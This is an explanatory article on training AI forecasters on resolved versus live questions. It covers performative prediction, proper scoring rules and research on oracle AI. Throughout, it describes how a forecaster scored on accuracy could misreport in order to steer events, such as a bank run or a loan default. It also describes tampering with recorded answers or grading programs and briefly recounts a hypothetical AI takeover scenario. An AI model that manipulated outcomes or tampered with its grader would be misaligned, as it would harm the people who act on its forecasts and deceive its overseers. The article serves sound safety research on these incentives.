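# Training AI forecasters on resolved questions or live questions: does using the past remove the incentive to influence events?

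## How a reward for accurate forecasts can reward influencing events

An AI forecaster is a language model that answers questions about future events with probabilities. Developers train it by comparing its forecasts with what happened and rewarding those that came close. Although the model only outputs probabilities, people sometimes act on them in ways that affect the event. The forecaster can then raise its score by influencing the event as well as by understanding it. Several developers train only on questions about the past, and one argument for doing so is that nobody can influence an event that is already over.

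### From a question to a reward

A forecasting question describes an event precisely enough that anyone can check, after a stated date, whether it happened. Forecasters call the yes-or-no answer the question's resolution. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model on 10,000 such questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money on events. Their test set includes "Will Apple launch an iPhone SE on February 19?" and "Will the highest temperature in London be between 37-38°F on February 16?"

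Trainers can use such questions without waiting months for the answers if the outcomes came after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training text is supposed to contain nothing. The trainers can look up those outcomes, but the model cannot have learned them from that text. In March 2026 the forecasting company Mantic described a run of this kind in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Its roughly 10,000 questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, all later than the model's knowledge cutoff. These are resolved questions, meaning that the outcome was already fixed when the model made the forecast that was scored. The outcome of a live question is still open at that point.

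Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let their model search the web, so they also had to filter out material that appeared after the simulated forecast date, the past date from which the model has to forecast each question. They follow one question from start to finish: "Will Donald Trump have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30?", with a simulated forecast date of 11 June 2026. The trained model searched, ran into the filter more than once, and submitted a probability of 0.20. The question resolved no. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. The model's score was 0.20² = 0.04. If the question had resolved yes, the score would have been 0.80² = 0.64.

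Reinforcement learning turns that score into changes in the model. The model attempts each question several times (eight, in both Mantic's run and Afifi's). Each complete attempt, with its searches, reasoning and final probability, is called a rollout. Turtel and colleagues set the reward at −(p − y)², where p is the forecast and y the outcome, which is the Brier score with a minus sign. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses the same reward on live questions. Suppose three rollouts on a question that resolved no gave 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50. Their rewards are −0.01, −0.04 and −0.25, with an average of −0.10. The update makes the first two rollouts more likely, because their rewards are above the average, and the third less likely. The further a rollout's reward is from the average, the stronger the update's effect.

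Apart from side penalties for problems such as gibberish, that update depends only on the score. It reinforces a rollout that scored well by luck as much as one that scored equally well through good judgment, and it would do the same for one that scored equally well because its forecast changed the event.

The choice of a squared difference matters. With a plain difference, a forecaster who believed an event had a 20% chance would do best by reporting 0, at an expected cost of 0.20 against 0.32 for the honest answer. The square repairs this. If the event's true probability is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected Brier score is

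q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is and does not depend on p. The term (p − q)² measures the forecaster's error and is zero only when p equals q. Forecasting honestly is therefore the only way to get the best expected score, and a scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. The logarithmic score, which rewards the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, is also strictly proper. Mantic found that training was steadier with the Brier score, perhaps because that score stays between 0 and 1.

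All this assumes that q is the same number whatever p is.

### Oracles, and forecasts that people read

AI safety researchers worried about that assumption well before anyone trained a language model on Polymarket. They were considering oracle AI, a system that only answers questions and takes no other action. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, cite a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the proposal. The proposal is attractive because a very capable system that pursues no goals of its own might be safer than an autonomous agent and still be useful.

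But a forecast can also influence what happens. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein give the example of a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the oracle gives. They also fear that a system scored on accuracy would use its answers to make the world more predictable, and that the most predictable worlds may be very bad for people. The second fear is a conjecture about systems far more powerful than a fine-tuned Polymarket forecaster, and no experiment supports it yet. The incentive to make the world more predictable, however, follows from the arithmetic of scoring, as the example below shows.

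*Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), begins with an early account of the same difficulty in economics. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with authority would cause economic activity and so disturb what it forecast. He thought this was a problem for social events but not for natural ones. Turtel's set of Polymarket questions includes both kinds. One is about the temperature in London, which no forecast alters. Another asks whether Donald Trump will say "Ukraine" at least twenty times at a press conference that day, and he could, in principle, look at the odds and adjust what he says. A channel from forecast to outcome is any causal path by which a forecast can change the event it is scored on. A performative prediction is a prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts.

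A prediction can make itself more or less likely to come true, and this influence isn't always unwelcome. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers take that road and fill it. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 survey, mentions medical predictions whose whole purpose is to prevent the illness they predict.

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that a forecast can be right even if publishing it affects the outcome, provided the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the probability it produces up the side, a continuous curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal where the two are equal. A forecast at that point is self-fulfilling because publishing it produces the probability it states. If the curve jumps, there may be no such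 forecast. For example, if a government always prevents a shortage when the forecast is 50% or above, and the shortage always happens when the forecast is lower, every forecast is wrong.

### A report of zero that beats the honest answer

A forecaster on a Brier reward will not necessarily give a self-fulfilling forecast, even when one exists. For example, a question might ask whether a parts supplier will default on its debts this year. The supplier's lenders read the forecast, and a high forecast makes them less willing to extend its loans. Suppose that publishing a forecast p makes the probability of default 0.12 + 0.4p, so that raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the probability of default by four.

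Solving p = 0.12 + 0.4p gives 0.20, the only self-fulfilling forecast. An honest forecaster would report it and have an expected Brier loss of 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. If the forecaster reports 0 instead, the lenders relax and the probability of default drops to 0.12. The expected loss is then also 0.12, because a forecast of 0 has a loss of 1 if the default happens and 0 otherwise. The forecaster therefore gets a better reward for a forecast that is 12 percentage points too low.

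| Report | Probability of default once lenders have read it | Expected loss with lenders reading | Expected loss if the probability stays at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.138 | 0.17 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The right-hand column shows the same reports when nobody reads them, so the risk stays at 0.20. The honest report then has a lower expected penalty (0.16) than a report of 0 (0.20), as it should under a proper scoring rule.

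Splitting the loss into unpredictability and error shows why reporting 0 gives a lower loss than the honest report. At the honest report, the loss of 0.16 is all unpredictability. Reporting 0 adds an error of 0.0144, but it also makes the event easier to predict, which lowers the unpredictability to 0.1056.

In this case the false report happens to help the supplier. With a riskier supplier, whose probability of default is 0.48 + 0.4p, the self-fulfilling forecast is 0.80 and the best-scoring report is 1, which raises the risk of default to 0.88. The reward favours reports that push the event towards the nearer certainty, regardless of whether that outcome is good for anyone.

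The gain from misreporting depends on how strongly the forecast influences the event. If the rule for the original supplier were 0.18 + 0.1p, the self-fulfilling forecast would still be 0.20. The best-scoring report would be about 0.16, against an actual risk just under 0.20, and its advantage over the honest forecast would shrink from 0.04 to about 0.001. One of Turtel's trained models scored 0.199 on 1,265 test questions, with a 95% interval from 0.187 to 0.211, so a test of that size could not detect an advantage of 0.001. For most questions, a single forecaster's influence is probably even weaker. The incentive is a concern where a forecast has many readers and the event depends on what they do, or where one system answers many such questions and small gains accumulate in training.

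### Why a better scoring rule does not solve it

The formal idea comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution of data. They let the distribution depend on the model. Writing θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear once people use it, they define the performative risk as

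PR(θ) = the expected loss ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters now appear in both the loss and the data. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if it best fits the data that its own use produces. In the supplier example, reporting 0 is optimal and reporting 0.20 is stable.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal forecasts can differ. A feature of the coin shifts its chance of heads by μ away from one half, and the forecaster's parameter θ shifts it by a further εθ. The stable parameter is μ/(1 − ε), while the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the stable forecast of heads is about 0.72. The loss-minimising forecast is 0.75, although the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. They also prove that the gap between the two parameters is at most 2Lε/γ, so the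 gap is small when influence is weak. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, L how fast the loss can change with the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of lowering the loss. Learning fits the forecast more closely to the world as it is, and steering changes the world so that the loss is lower. If the forecaster in the supplier example switches from the honest forecast of 0.20 to 0, its expected loss under the old risk of default rises to 0.20. Steering then lowers the loss by 0.08, to 0.12.

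Oesterheld and colleagues asked which scoring rule would make an expert, human or machine, report a self-fulfilling forecast when forecasts affect outcomes. They assume that the expert maximises its expected score and knows how its report affects outcomes, but that the person paying for the forecast does not know this.

They first show that no strictly proper scoring rule guarantees that an honest forecast scores best. For any such rule, and any self-fulfilling forecast short of complete certainty, the world can respond to forecasts in a way that makes that forecast the only self-fulfilling one but lets a different report score higher. The proof starts from a world in which every report comes true exactly. Every report is then honest, but some other report has a higher expected score than the chosen one. Weakening the influence very slightly leaves only the chosen forecast self-fulfilling.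 Because the expected score changes continuously, the other report still scores higher.

Nor are such cases rare. If the scoring rule is smooth (twice differentiable), and the world's response is a smooth function drawn at random from a distribution that does not pile up probability on particular values or slopes, then with probability 1 no report short of certainty is both best-scoring and self-fulfilling. The Brier score makes the reason easy to see. When the response is a straight line of slope α, a best-scoring report strictly between 0 and 1 must satisfy

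p − f(p) = α(p − ½),

where f(p) is the probability the report produces. The two sides are both zero only if the forecast has no influence or the report happens to be exactly one half.

For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the best report differs from the resulting probability by at most L times the report's distance from one half, where L is the steepest slope of the response. If L is below 1, there is only one self-fulfilling forecast, and the best report differs from it by at most L/(1 − L) times the report's distance from one half. Both bounds require the response to be differentiable at the best report. For the supplier, the bounds are 0.20 and 0.33, and the actual differences are 0.12 and 0.20.

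In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear responses, the best-scoring report was on average 0.100 away from the true distribution, which is a large error for a forecaster. But random responses are weak evidence of how strongly real readers react, so the figure is better taken as a warning that large errors are possible than as an estimate of their size in practice.

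With two outcomes, a different scoring rule can shrink the gap. For any limit on the slope and any tolerance, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a proper scoring rule that keeps the best report within the tolerance. But their rule makes accuracy matter exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this problem. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can push the error below a floor that, when the influence is small, grows at least in proportion to the influence. This limit is relevant to Mantic, which is already training on multiple-choice questions such as election results.

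Even a rule that guaranteed near-honest reports would leave the forecaster a choice among them when several forecasts are self-fulfilling. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts the chance of a bank run, with a response curve on which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting probability of a run. Under the Brier score, the best report on their curve is 100%, which makes a run about 95% likely and has an expected loss of 0.054. An honest forecast of 10% has an expected loss of 0.09.

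A trained forecaster's reports also depend on how its developers update it. Suppose they publish a forecast, record how often the event follows, fit the model to those outcomes, and repeat. The supplier forecast then climbs from 0 to 0.12, then 0.168, then 0.187, and settles at 0.20. Because each fit treats the outcomes as fixed, this method never rewards the model for influencing the event. Reinforcement learning on published forecasts can reward influence, because the model tries different reports and each one affects the outcome it is scored against. The update strengthens whichever reports scored well, and on average the report of 0 scores best.

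Changing the scoring rule therefore does not remove the incentive, and Rubi and Johannes know of no training method that makes a model more likely to become a "consequence-blind" forecaster, one that disregards the effects of its own answer. Earlier proposals mostly tried to remove the influence, for example by having the forecaster predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Training on past events is a simpler way to attempt this.

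The proposed safeguard is to grade the model only on resolved questions, whose outcomes were fixed before it made its forecasts. A forecast then cannot change the outcome it is scored against, so training rewards the model for accuracy and never for influencing the event.

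## When a resolved question closes the channel from forecast to outcome

For the safeguard to work, a model's forecast must not influence the outcome used to grade it. Suppose developers read a forecast, act on it, and then compute the training update from whether it came true. The forecast gets credit for everything that followed from it, including its effect on readers, so training favours forecasts that make themselves come true. If nobody sees the forecast until its question has resolved, no reader can react in time, and the forecast gets credit only for being close to the outcome. A question that had already resolved before the forecast was made meets this condition without secrecy, because even publishing the forecast could not change a past event.

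*Agent Incentives* (2021) turns the principle into a test on a diagram. The diagram's nodes are the model's decision, its reward and the variables in between, and its arrows run from causes to effects. The model has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if, under every optimal policy, the decision's effect on that variable changes the model's expected reward. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the reward.

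A published forecast on a live question can affect its own score in two ways. It can influence readers, whose actions can change the event and therefore the recorded answer. It also affects the score directly, because the score compares the forecast with the answer. If the event is over before the model makes its forecast, only the direct effect remains, which trains the model to be accurate. The model would still score better if the event had gone differently, but it cannot change the event. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) compares this position to wishing that gravity were weaker.

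An arrow means only that one thing may depend on another. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) therefore points out that a diagram can show that an incentive is absent but never that it is present. A missing chain rules out the incentive for a model of any ability, while an unbroken chain is a reason to measure whether the incentive exists. These conclusions depend on the diagram being accurate. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* warns that diagrams often only approximate reality, and cites the Super Mario game, in which the right sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code, a possibility nobody would have thought to include in a diagram.

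A settled outcome also restores the assumption behind the Brier score, that the probability q is the same whatever the model reports. For an event that has already happened, q is the share of yes answers among questions that look alike on the evidence given to the model. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls a target forecast-invariant when

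P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where Y is the outcome, A is whatever the forecast is conditional on, and do(F) means that someone sets the forecast by hand. If this holds, P(Y | A) is the only correct forecast.

Heitzig notes in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (2026) that when several forecasts of a future event are self-fulfilling, as in the bank-run example, a predictor scored on what happens can choose whichever forecast it prefers. The predictor no longer has this choice once the event is over.

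*AlphaBet* (2026) relies on this when it trains a forecasting agent on resolved questions. It proves that, with a strictly proper score, the policies that earn the highest training reward are also the best forecasters. The proof assumes that no information about the outcome reaches the agent except through the dated evidence it may see, but it needs no assumption about how readers react.

### The order of the dates

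A resolved question closes the channel from forecast to outcome only if the event was settled before the model made the graded forecast. Anyone with access to the training log can check this by comparing the two dates. The date when the trainer updated the model makes no difference.

Suppose that in January developers publish a forecast of whether a parts supplier will default that year, then update the model the following February, once the outcome is known. Lenders will have read the forecast in January. If a forecast of 0 made them relax and so lowered the risk of default, as in the 0.12 + 0.4p example, the February update still rewards the model for that influence. The stored forecast is therefore a forecast on a live question, as are those that *FutureWorld* collects and rewards after resolution.

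Suppose the developers instead discard the January forecast and have the model attempt the question again in February, using only evidence from before the previous January. The question, the answer and the date of the update stay the same, but the model now makes its forecast after the outcome, so the forecast cannot have helped to cause it.

The settlement date is the last moment at which anything could change the answer the grader will use. A question about whether something will happen by 30 June can settle as yes in May, but it usually cannot settle as no until the deadline has passed. An answer can also stay open after the period it covers. If a panel rules in mid-July on whether a ceasefire held throughout June, a forecast published on 5 July could sway the panel, so the settlement date is the date of the ruling.

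Whether a forecast could affect the outcome depends on when the model actually ran, not on the simulated date. In Afifi and colleagues' question about a diplomatic meeting with Iran, the simulated forecast date was 11 June and the deadline was 30 June. The model ran after the question had resolved, so its forecast could not affect the outcome, even though the outcome was still open on the simulated date. The same applies when a model forecasts one event from several simulated dates, as in *AlphaBet* and in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which uses four rollouts for each date.

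A rollout with many searches takes time, and the agent could influence events before it submits its probability. The safe test is therefore whether the question settled before the rollout started, and every graded rollout has to pass it separately. If developers save computing time by mixing fresh rollouts with forecasts stored from an earlier deployment, the stored forecasts can fail the test even though all the outcomes are now known.

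### What the knowledge cutoff contributes

A forecast cannot influence an outcome that is already settled, whether it was settled before or after the model's knowledge cutoff. For example, no forecast can change who won the 2018 World Cup, although the final took place long before any current model's cutoff. Training on that question is a poor way to teach forecasting because the model probably remembers the answer, a problem developers usually avoid by choosing questions that settled after the cutoff.

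| When the event was settled | Can the forecast influence it? | Does the model have to forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the knowledge cutoff | No | Perhaps not, since it may remember the answer |
| After the cutoff but before the rollout | No | Yes, if no later information reaches it |
| After the rollout began | Yes, if there is a channel | Yes |

A developer who checks only that every outcome came after the cutoff could approve a dataset made up entirely of stored live forecasts, because live questions pass that check as easily as resolved ones.

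During training, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) gives the model evidence that was available before each question resolved but may be later than the model's training cutoff. The newer evidence better informs the forecast without making the model any more able to influence the outcome.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) advises developers to document the cutoff and origin of their data, because resolved questions may already appear in a model's training text. If the model has read the answers, its score is a poor measure of foresight. But even a model that had memorised every answer would earn none of its reward by influencing the outcomes.

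### Changing the recorded answer or the score

A model may be unable to influence the event behind a resolved question, but a program calculates the model's score from a stored record of that event. Both the program and the record exist while the model is running.

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) originally thought a simple grader was enough. He argued that a model can neither hack its reward nor make its own predictions come true if its output goes only to a secure program that measures the output's distance from an independently produced answer. Alex Turner objected in the comments that the grader is a physical system in the same world as the model, so the model's output might affect it. He thought that even with a grader that is hard to hack, developers would still be running a system that is searching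 for ways to harm them. Dai replied that the risk seemed much smaller when the output stayed in a memory buffer until grading. Paul Christiano added that gradient descent would not optimise for hacking the grader anyway.

Christiano's point holds for supervised learning, the subject of the post, where the update follows the slope of the loss. For a loss of (p − y)², the slope with respect to the forecast p is 2(p − y). This slope is calculated with the answer y held constant, so the update doesn't reward changing y. A model that forced its loss to zero would stop receiving updates, as Christiano noted. But most of the forecasters described so far learn by reinforcement, where the update depends only on the score and so would strengthen a rollout that tampered successfully.

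Everitt and colleagues distinguish between tampering with the reward function (here, the grading program) and tampering with its input (here, the recorded answer). The difference affects how strongly training reinforces tampering when a trainer compares several rollouts on the same question. Suppose the answer is yes and seven of eight rollouts report a probability of 0.20, each earning a reward of −0.64. The eighth reports 0 and changes its own score to 0, the best possible. The group average is then −0.56, and the tampering rollout is 0.56 above it. Suppose the eighth rollout instead changes the shared answer to no before grading. The other seven now score −0.04, the average is −0.035, and the tampering rollout is only 0.035 above it. The smaller difference weakens the reinforcement, but some trainers divide these differences by the spread of rewards within the group, which makes the two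 updates equally strong.

Tampering therefore rewards the current rollout for influencing the record of the event, although the event itself stays the same. The likelihood of tampering depends mostly on what the model can access. A model that only writes a number into a buffer has very little opportunity to tamper. Everitt and colleagues judged that the reinforcement learning agents of their time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously, but forecasting agents have since acquired more tools. *Forecast-Dojo* gives the models in its training experiment Python and up to 200 tool calls per forecast. It also withholds the realised outcomes from the agent. This keeps the agent from reading them, but developers need a separate restriction to keep an agent with code tools from overwriting them.

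The exchange with Turner and Christiano changed Wei Dai's mind about how much a secure grader achieves. As long as no tampering occurs, a model that tries to minimise the true distance between its forecast and the answer behaves exactly like one that tries to minimise whatever number the grader produces, so the two get the same scores. A secure grader removes the reward for tampering, but it does not determine which of these models training produces. Even a model that tries to minimise the true distance could do so by changing the answer. Dai concluded that developers would want a model that acts as though it had no influence on the answer even when it has some, which he called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

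### Choosing a model by its live record

Developers favour one forecaster over another through training updates, but also by deciding which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to release and when to replace it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a predictor whose training objective, updates and choice of checkpoint do not depend on the consequences of deploying its answers. They specifically rule out choosing among checkpoints by their errors after deployment.

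Suppose developers train two checkpoints only on resolved questions, and one gives the honest forecast of 0.20 for the supplier while the other gives 0. The developers try each for a year on many similar suppliers, publish the forecasts, and keep the checkpoint with the lower Brier score. That will probably be the one that gives 0, because its expected loss is lower. The forecasts used to choose between the checkpoints failed the date test, even though every training rollout passed it.

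In a comment on Wei Dai's post, Ofer described an extreme version of this selection, in which an algorithm randomises a model's parameters whenever the model fails at a task and otherwise leaves them alone. After a long enough run, the surviving model will behave in ways that help it succeed at future tasks, if such a model exists. Ofer later accepted that gradient descent does not work this way, and Christiano said that most algorithms in use roughly converge on maximising reward within a single episode. But a company would be running something close to Ofer's algorithm if it kept a forecaster while its public record was good and retrained it from scratch when that record worsened.

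This selection is weak with two or three candidates but becomes stronger if an automated process compares hundreds. Evan Hubinger gives population-based training, which selects among many models trained side by side, as a method that explicitly encourages models to perform well across episodes. Christiano spots such problems by asking whether having some property makes a policy more likely to come out of the algorithm. That question covers the whole development process, including the choices people make between training runs. The released model may have been selected because of its influence on events, even though no individual rollout was rewarded for that influence.

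### Outcomes that earlier forecasts helped to produce

The date test covers the forecast being trained, but people may have read other forecasts while the event was still open. For example, participants in some of the events that Turtel and colleagues' model trained on could see Polymarket's public odds.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a cycle in which a model's predictions change its surroundings, and those surroundings supply the data for the next model. Credit scoring is a familiar example. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* cites Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale's argument that a score can create the financial distress it is supposed only to indicate, because calling someone a credit risk raises what they pay to borrow. If a lender trains its next model on the resulting defaults, the old scores have helped cause the outcomes in the training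 data, even though those outcomes were settled before training began.

Training on a resolved question does not reward the current rollout for influence, because nothing the model reports now can change the answer. However, the model can still learn a correlation that exists because of earlier forecasts.

In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, a newspaper forecasts a bank run, and the chance of a run would match the forecast if the newspaper published 10%, 60% or 90%. Suppose an earlier model published 90% for many similar banks, and about nine in ten of them had runs. A new model trained on those resolved questions would score best by forecasting 90% for such banks. If it then replaced the earlier model and published the same figure, the runs would continue, even though it had never been rewarded for causing one. It would have learned the 90% rate as a fact about banks, when the rate depended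 on the earlier model's choice of forecast.

Forecasters that operate at the same time can influence one another in this way too. Suppose several firms forecast the stock market, and each trains its model only on a random selection of forecasts that it keeps hidden. Unless they all hide their forecasts on the same occasions, traders will often see one firm's forecast while another's is hidden. Each model then learns from prices that rival forecasts have moved. If the models are similar, predicting what a similar model would have announced may be a good way to predict the price. The firms could end up with the self-confirming forecasts they were trying to avoid, even though no hidden forecast ever moved a price. This thought experiment assumes that traders pay close attention to the forecasts. A model trained on resolved questions can be affected in the same way by earlier forecasters, whose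 forecasts may have moved the outcomes it learns from.

Ordinary accuracy tests may miss the problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a medical model can harm patients through the decisions it informs and still look accurate, because the harm makes its predictions come true. A new forecaster that has learned such a pattern would also score well on other questions from the same period.

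It is also hard to subtract the old forecasts' effect afterwards. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang note in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that a model's predictions are usually a fixed function of its input features. In lending, for example, two borrowers with identical features get identical scores, so the records contain no pair that differs only in the score. An analyst therefore cannot easily tell whether people defaulted because of a bad score or because of the circumstances behind it. Deleting the old forecasts from the evidence would not help, because the outcomes would still reflect their effect and the model would attribute it to something else.

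Bengio and colleagues allow the consequences of past predictions into the training data, but only as ordinary observations in a later run. They also want the predictor to treat a published prediction as an action with effects, so they suggest setting up small cases in which a prediction influences its outcome and adding the results to the data. Developers of a forecasting model could get similar evidence by randomly choosing which forecasts to publish and comparing the outcomes of published and unpublished ones. Without such evidence, the safest questions are those whose outcomes no forecast could have affected, such as the temperature in London.

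### Checking each channel

The influence of earlier forecasts is the only channel below that the order of events, access controls and selection rules cannot close.

| Channel | What the current model can gain | What closes it | Evidence that it is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers act on the forecast and change the event | A reward for influence | The event is settled before the rollout starts | Timestamps for every graded rollout, with a sample of settlement dates checked against outside sources |
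| The forecast sways a late ruling on what happened | A reward for influence | The ruling is final before the rollout starts | The date of the final ruling, recorded separately from the date of the event |
| The rollout changes the recorded answer | A reward for influence on the record | The rollout has no write access to the answers | A copy made before the first rollout that still matches the answers after the last, and a log of attempted writes |
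| The rollout changes the grader or its own score | A reward for influence on the score | The grader runs where the rollout cannot reach it | Identical scores when a separate machine recalculates them from the saved forecasts and the protected copy of the answers |
| Developers choose a checkpoint by its published live record | No reward for a rollout, but a better chance of release | Developers choose only by scores on resolved questions | A selection rule written in advance, and a record of every score that developers consulted |
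| Earlier forecasts helped to produce the past outcome | No reward for influence, only a correlation to learn | Questions on which earlier forecasts could have had no effect | A plausible account of why nobody could have acted on them, or similar outcomes whether or not a randomly chosen forecast was published |

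## How a forecaster trained on the past behaves once its forecasts are read

Training on resolved questions gives the model no chance to influence an outcome, so it neither rewards the model for doing so nor teaches it not to. The training therefore does not determine what the finished model will do when people read its forecasts while events are still open.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve the learner's score, and hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent. They describe offline training as a common way to hide the incentive to influence events, but warn that it may be brittle if developers don't know what would reveal the incentive. They also point out that the behaviour can still occur incidentally when the incentive is hidden.

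### Two forecasters with the same training record

A consequence-blind forecaster chooses its answer without considering the effects of giving it. The term comes from Rubi and Johannes's *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, the post with the stock-market oracle. An error-minimising forecaster makes its actual error as small as it can, including by changing the event it is forecasting.

Suppose developers train on resolved questions about bank runs, in which so many depositors withdraw at once that the bank runs out of cash. Nobody published forecasts for these banks, and one in ten banks with a certain profile had a run. Both forecasters report 10% for any bank with that profile, because the outcome is fixed and 10% minimizes expected Brier loss. They therefore earn the same rewards and receive the same updates, no matter how many past banks the developers add to the training set.

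Now a newspaper publishes the forecast for a bank with the same profile that is still open. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of this example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% were all self-fulfilling. A simple curve with those three points gives the probability of a run after a published forecast p as

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

| Forecast | Probability of a run if depositors read it | Expected loss if they read it | Expected loss on a past bank |
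|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 | 0.90 |

The consequence-blind forecaster still reports 10%, and the risk of a run stays at 10%. The error-minimising forecaster reports 100% because doing so raises the risk to about 95%, and a nearly certain run is easier to forecast than an unlikely one.

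A third kind of forecaster would also have passed this training. It takes its readers' reactions into account but reports the probability it believes, so it could honestly publish 10%, 60% or 90%. Rubi and Johannes give a similar example, in which a forecast of either 80% or 30% would be accurate once published. A forecaster that maximises its expected score prefers 80%, because the outcome would then be more predictable. An honest forecaster has no preference between them and needs some other way to choose.

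Readers may act on a forecast even when doing so helps to bring about a bad outcome. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that people may do this when it is individually rational. For example, a depositor who expects a bank run is right to withdraw early.

A model that has never met a self-fulfilling prophecy in training might still think of one. A capable model could deduce from first principles that such prophecies exist, and a language model has probably read about bank runs. In an extreme version of this argument, a superintelligent model asked to complete a text supposes that a hostile AI has taken over the world and filled it with completions that corrupt any model that reads them. Since most completions would then be of this kind, the model outputs one, becomes corrupted and carries out the takeover. One reply is that this is far-fetched, and much less worrying than the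 usual concerns about AI agents. That is a good answer to the takeover story, but causing a bank run takes only ordinary knowledge of depositors. It is less clear whether the model would choose its forecast to improve its score.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways a forecaster could come to use its influence over events without anyone deliberately training it to. A model might search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score, because developers built it to or because it learned to. Selection pressures other than gradient descent, such as population-based training or economic competition, might favour models that use their influence. Developers might also create powerful models without relying on gradient-based updates. Finally, a model trained entirely on historical data might start using its influence when deployed somewhere it knows it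 has some.

### What the model might have learned to predict

Rubi and Johannes classify forecasters in several ways, first by whether they are factual or counterfactual. A factual forecaster predicts the real world, where depositors read the newspaper. A counterfactual forecaster predicts a world where its forecast has no influence, for example because it stays hidden, so it reports 10% for the bank.

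Predicting a counterfactual world does not by itself make a forecaster safe. Rubi and Johannes compare such a forecaster to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman. The person knows the fight is fictional but may still choose an answer to impress friends. Likewise, a forecaster could predict what would happen if its forecasts were hidden, but choose its words for their effect on real depositors. Rubi and Johannes conclude that a counterfactual forecaster is safer exactly to the extent that it is consequence-blind.

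The choice of counterfactual also matters. If the forecaster predicts what would happen in a world where it does not exist, people there still want an answer, so they build another forecaster, which faces the same problem. If it predicts what would happen in a world where nobody can build forecasters, that world may be too different from ours for the predictions to be useful. Rubi and Johannes suggest instead using a world where a simpler system with a fixed set of probabilities has replaced the forecaster. They also note that nobody knows how to train for a world without forecasters, since no real question resolves in one.

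Forecasters also differ in whether they are myopic. A myopic forecaster optimises only its accuracy on the current question, while a non-myopic one also takes into account how its answer affects later questions. A non-myopic forecaster that maximises its total accuracy benefits from a rapid stream of easy questions, and one that minimises its total inaccuracy benefits from not being asked anything again. Either of these non-myopic forecasters might give the newspaper a poor forecast for one bank to change what the newspaper asks next.

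Myopia rules out that kind of sacrifice, but a myopic forecaster can still report 100% for the bank, because the resulting run improves its score on the current question. Rubi and Johannes think myopia is quite likely necessary for safety and may be close to sufficient, depending on how dangerous it is for a forecaster to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts.

A forecaster may also care about being accurate at the time it makes a forecast or about being accurate in hindsight. If a model that cared about hindsight had published a 10% probability of a bank run and later got an opportunity to affect the bank, it would try to make that forecast look right, presumably by preventing the run. No such opportunity arises in training, so both kinds of forecaster score equally well there.

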